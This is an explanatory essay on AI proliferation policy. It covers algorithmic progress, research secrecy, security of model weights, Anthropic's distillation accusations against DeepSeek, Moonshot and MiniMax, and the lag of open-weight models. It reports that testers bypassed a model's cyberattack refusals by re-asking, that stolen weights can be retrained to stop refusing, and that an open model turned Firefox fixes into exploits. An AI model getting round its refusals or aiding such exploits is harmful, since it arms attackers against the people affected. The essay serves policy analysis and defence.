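Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of the gains from insights depend on having chips. Ho's 2024 work had implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. This accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another tenfold.

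Much of the rest appeared when they compared designs at different scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and DeepMind's rule together made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. The extrapolation is long, because the largest models they trained for it had fewer than 30 million weights.

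If they are right, a group with few chips gains less from a stolen insight than a leading developer would, and the worked example overstates how fast small data centres catch up. The result is less encouraging for secrecy. Both big insights were published in papers, and the transformer's advantage was smaller at the scales used in 2017 than it is now, so an official deciding then what to classify could easily have left the transformer unclassified.

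These findings leave out the latest methods. The data on 809 models ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because it does not include the compute they use for that. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier looked less dependent on training compute, though compute still mattered most. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models became common. Methods may therefore contribute a larger share of progress now than these studies suggest.

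### What companies already keep to themselves

Companies seem to have become less open about how they train their largest models. Mertens and colleagues had trouble finding figures for size and training data, and for 16 models they relied on an outside website's estimates. Leaving out the models with uncertain figures did not change their main result.

Some of this secrecy seems to work. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score, so good methods apparently don't reach everyone at once. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that these companies had any advantage. Two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. If a company can't reliably repeat its own best results, a spy may have trouble working out what to steal.

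### The case for restricting research

A company can protect its own methods by staying silent, but that doesn't stop others from publishing theirs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, goes further and argues that governments may one day want to prevent the training of dangerous models and should keep that option open. The proposed system would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and gather chips into monitored data centres.

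Better methods would undermine this ban by letting developers train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without crossing the limit, or on a group of chips too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip eventually became enough, the system would fail. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. The 1946 consultants' plan to end secrecy also made one exception, for research on atomic explosives.

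Barnett admits that such a restriction would be hard to verify. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly, but the researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments might also refuse to open secret programmes to inspection. Few people can advance the state of the art, which would help because others might notice if those people disappeared into a secret project. Small numbers also helped the physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940, but they shared a fear of Germany, while AI researchers work for competing companies and governments.

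In the United States, classifying AI research would also raise a First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it would be a classic prior restraint, like the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*. The government's evidence would be weaker than in 1979, when it could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. Nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when Mark and Scher wrote.

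They also think the First Amendment probably protects training methods, which people write down and discuss, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. If so, the government would have the least power over training methods, which are already the hardest part of AI to guard.

Mark and Scher still regard the Atomic Energy Act as a usable precedent, but no agency has the authority today, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Even then, the process might be too slow. By their count, getting permission to send companies a standard set of questions can take more than 200 days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it would nearly halve in that time.

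One argument for strict secrecy in AI is that its physical ingredients are easier to get than plutonium. This is a good reason to want secrecy, but it doesn't make secrecy easier to achieve when AI research takes place in companies and universities around the world.

### When AI does the research

These proposals assume that people do the research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Inspectors can interview scientists, but they would have to pick out automated research from the other programs running in a data centre.

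AI systems that do research would also make it harder to keep a method secret for long. The value of guarding a method depends partly on how soon someone else would find it anyway, as Kidder argued about the hydrogen bomb. A developer with thousands of AI researchers might independently find a rival's method in weeks. But fewer employees would need to know each method, which should reduce leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that a company's own AI tools could reveal protected research to staff who aren't cleared to see it.

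Chip controls could become more important if AI systems do AI research, because these systems run on chips and need more of them to test their ideas. The industry's human research and engineering staff grows by about 23% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but a developer could add AI researchers as fast as it could add chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if new methods work only at large scale, even a sudden leap in their quality brings limited gains until the developer has enough compute to use them.

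The same paper points out that AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Such methods would weaken chip controls the most, because people with few chips could use them too.

Outsiders might be able to tell when AI starts to speed up research. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. It also depends on published test scores, so it would miss a speedup at a company that kept its best models for its own research.

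## Trained AI models: costly to make, cheap to copy

Developers use chips and research methods to train a model. The chips are scarce, but the trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models came to about one terabyte earlier this year, which fits on a portable drive. Newer ones are bigger. Forkast (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each.

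Training takes so much more computing because it involves far more text. In the earlier example, a single H100 chip would need about 475 years to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each fragment it writes, instead of six, because the program no longer adjusts the weights. A thousand-word answer is about 1,300 fragments long:

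operations ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,300 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴

The same H100 could do that much arithmetic in under a second, but answers take longer in practice because the chip must also fetch the weights from memory. For the largest models, the number of chips a user needs depends on memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four can just fit a one-terabyte model. At November's rental price of $7.19 an hour each, four cost about $29 an hour.

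A thief who steals a kilogram of nuclear material cannot copy it to get more. Model weights are more like microbe collections, which inventories protect poorly because microbes multiply. Stolen weights are also more immediately useful than a leaked bomb design, because a thief can run them on a server that any business can rent.

What anyone can still control therefore depends mostly on who has the file.

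### A model that stays inside the company

A company has the most control over a model that it alone uses. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with 32 specialists to work out how to protect weights. Most staff who use a model never need to read the whole weight file, so the weights are easier to guard than a research method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who later extended RAND's work to research methods, think a company might reasonably protect its weights against state agencies while giving its methods only ordinary commercial protection.

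The study still lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider control of a computer. Its five security levels correspond to the same kinds of attacker as those in the later study. At the second level, the company keeps weights only on servers. At the third, staff can use the model only through software designed to stop them from copying it. The fourth adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored.

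Limiting how fast data can leave is useful because weights are so much larger than the text a model writes. A company that sends answers to 10,000 customers at once, at 100 characters a second each, sends about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy a terabyte, and one trying to hide in 1% of the traffic would need more than three years. Compressing the weights first would shorten both times, and the limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

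Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving into the third, perhaps with some measures from the fourth. If so, they may stop ordinary criminals but probably not a determined intelligence agency. Work on the fifth level has only begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) provides a first version of its detailed requirements.

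A government might also want a dangerous model destroyed, which is especially hard to verify. Inspectors can watch someone dilute uranium, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a file is gone. Switzerland had the same problem with the Khan network's bomb plans. Training leaves copies of a model's weights on many chips, and developers save the weights repeatedly during training. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records might not be sufficient proof, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off.

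### A model offered as a service

Most customers of the leading American AI companies never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet and get answers, so the company can look for misuse, block some answers, ban customers, and change or withdraw the model. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA depends on this arrangement, because a user with the weights could run the model without the classifier.

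Users can sometimes get around these controls by opening accounts under false names or wording requests so that the filters miss them. But the company can correct a weakness for everyone as soon as it finds it, while the publisher of a bomb design has no control over copies already released.

A model's answers can also pass on some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models, and RAND counts distillation among the ways of stealing a model, even though it doesn't involve taking the weights.

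### The distillation dispute

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests aimed to collect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
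| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

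OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The company said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

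DeepSeek had answered earlier accusations in 2025 by saying that its R1 model had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, although the web pages in its training data contained some AI-written text. Critics of the American companies respond that those companies trained their own models on text taken from the internet, which Just Security calls an obvious counterargument. This is a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads abilities.

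The accusers also have a commercial interest, because they sell access to their models and a competitor that learns from the answers can avoid some research costs and charge less. Anthropic also supports chip export controls and used the accusations to defend them. It argued that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because much of the progress came from American models and distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Distillation is probably happening, since three companies have reported it, but all three benefit if people believe it explains their rivals' success.

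It is much less certain how much ability distillation transfers. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the Chinese companies, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability and the developer. If the average exchange was 2,000 fragments long, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion fragments, or about 0.3% of the text in the training example above. That is far too little to replace the main training. But developers teach reasoning and coding in a later stage that uses much less data, and a few million good examples could help considerably there. DeepSeek allegedly accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, which could hardly explain most of its progress.

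There is some indirect evidence that distillation matters. Z.AI's flagship model was late after American companies made their models harder to distil. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest leading models at cyberattacks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). According to The Decoder, this fits the accusation against Moonshot, presumably because a copied model would be weaker at things its makers had not copied. A shortage of chips could produce the same result.

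A hosted service thus gives a company good control over how customers use its model but less over what competitors learn from it. Anthropic now looks for repetitive requests from coordinated accounts and shares warning signs with other companies, but new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

### After a theft

A thief who gets the weights doesn't need to distil anything. According to RAND, the thief would need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of its generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so a thief could have generated a 100,000-word book for under 70 cents.

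Few AI models are publicly known to have been stolen or leaked. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and the copies could not be retrieved. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Both leaks support RAND's emphasis on limiting how many people have access.

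A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, as the Soviet Union did with the American bomb design, so a theft does not necessarily make the model widely available. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further copying if only a small group has the weights, but they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

The number of chips the thief has still limits what they can do. Four chips might be enough to get advice on making a weapon, but attacking thousands of networks at once would take many copies of the model and a large data centre, which governments can look for. The company's safeguards don't prevent misuse, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

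### Open release

A company that publishes its weights gives up nearly all of these controls. It cannot ban a user, repair a safeguard in copies people have already downloaded, or take the model back. RAND excluded published models from its study because guarding any particular copy would be pointless. The publisher can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused cyberattack tasks from British testers, who got past the refusals by asking again.

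Open release has advantages. A hospital or law firm can run the model without sending its records to anyone, and the developer cannot suddenly withdraw it. Researchers can study the weights, including for safety. Users pay only for computing, and competition keeps prices down. Atoms for Peace had similar benefits, but governments could at least ask for safeguards on the reactors they exported.

The decision whether to publish a model's weights is the last effective control, and governments have mostly left it to the companies. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some leading models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly does not cover open models. One legal route for controlling nuclear information would be to apply the "born secret" rule to weights, but this is untested.

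### How far open-weight models trail

The damage from an open release depends on how capable the model is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones that performed about as well at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

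The institute used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older, at roughly half the cost per run.

Later figures are similar. The table also uses estimates from *Open-weight models*, a collection published by Epoch AI, which is a research group that tracks AI progress.

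| What the tests measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyberattacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown since July. Both may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where the questions were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

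All these estimates also count from the day a closed model went on sale. Its developer had the model earlier and could have started preparing for the risks then.

The lag depends on whether companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing their best models. If the new chip rule slows Moonshot and Z.AI as much as they fear, the lag could grow. Even if export controls cannot stop an ability from spreading, they might delay when anyone can download a model that has it.

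After that day, the hardware needed keeps shrinking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the best models within a year.

### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan around this delay instead of trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. She was responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted to keep such abilities from terrorists by tracking chips and guarding weights.

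Toner accepts their fear that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she objects that they target a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner make a dangerous virus, and every year more people can train a model with that ability as training gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Officials would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

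Toner calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, and ends when the ability becomes widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

If a leading model first shows the ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, defenders have six months. If tests had given clear warning the previous July, defenders would have had a year. Governments can therefore lengthen this buffer by improving forecasts as well as by delaying release, and Toner supports a limited delay for that reason.

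Toner would use the time to build defences. Against cyberattacks, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and developers could build the newest models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a specialist in either field.

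An experiment by Epoch AI in October shows how little time some defenders have. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before they send users the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Many organisations with old equipment and few technical staff can't adapt so easily.

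### Harms without a good defence

Delay is useful only if people can do something worthwhile with the time. Some harms may have no adequate defence, or none that anyone could build in six months, and a buffer would only postpone them. Nuclear weapons are an example, since no city can adapt to a nuclear explosion. An engineered disease might also spread before anyone had a vaccine, even if governments had prepared well.

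Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. But she thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail and would require very intrusive surveillance. Barnett argues instead that if nobody can contain a catastrophically dangerous model once it exists, governments need to be able to prevent its training.

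Toner's approach is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair the flaws that attackers use, than for engineered diseases. Even for cyberattacks, people disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that such systems could stop millions of other attacks. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

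*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out more systematically what defenders can do after an ability has spread. It describes five steps from ability to harm: someone develops the ability, others get it, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Controls on chips and weights address the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the last three. Adaptation can make harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

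For example, the threat of prosecution might deter people from attacking a hospital's computers, better software might keep them out, and backup systems might keep patients alive if they got in. None of these has to work perfectly if the others work reasonably well. This partly answers the objection about harms that have no defence, because a government that cannot block an attack may still be able to make it harder to attempt.

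In these terms, guarding plutonium and uranium is avoidance, and so is screening DNA orders. A cyberattack needs no comparable ingredient, so reducing the harm depends more on defence and remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, but acknowledge that it can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They had no deadline for that, but with AI they have roughly half a year to adapt, which is the current lag between the release of a leading model and the release of an open model with the same capabilities.
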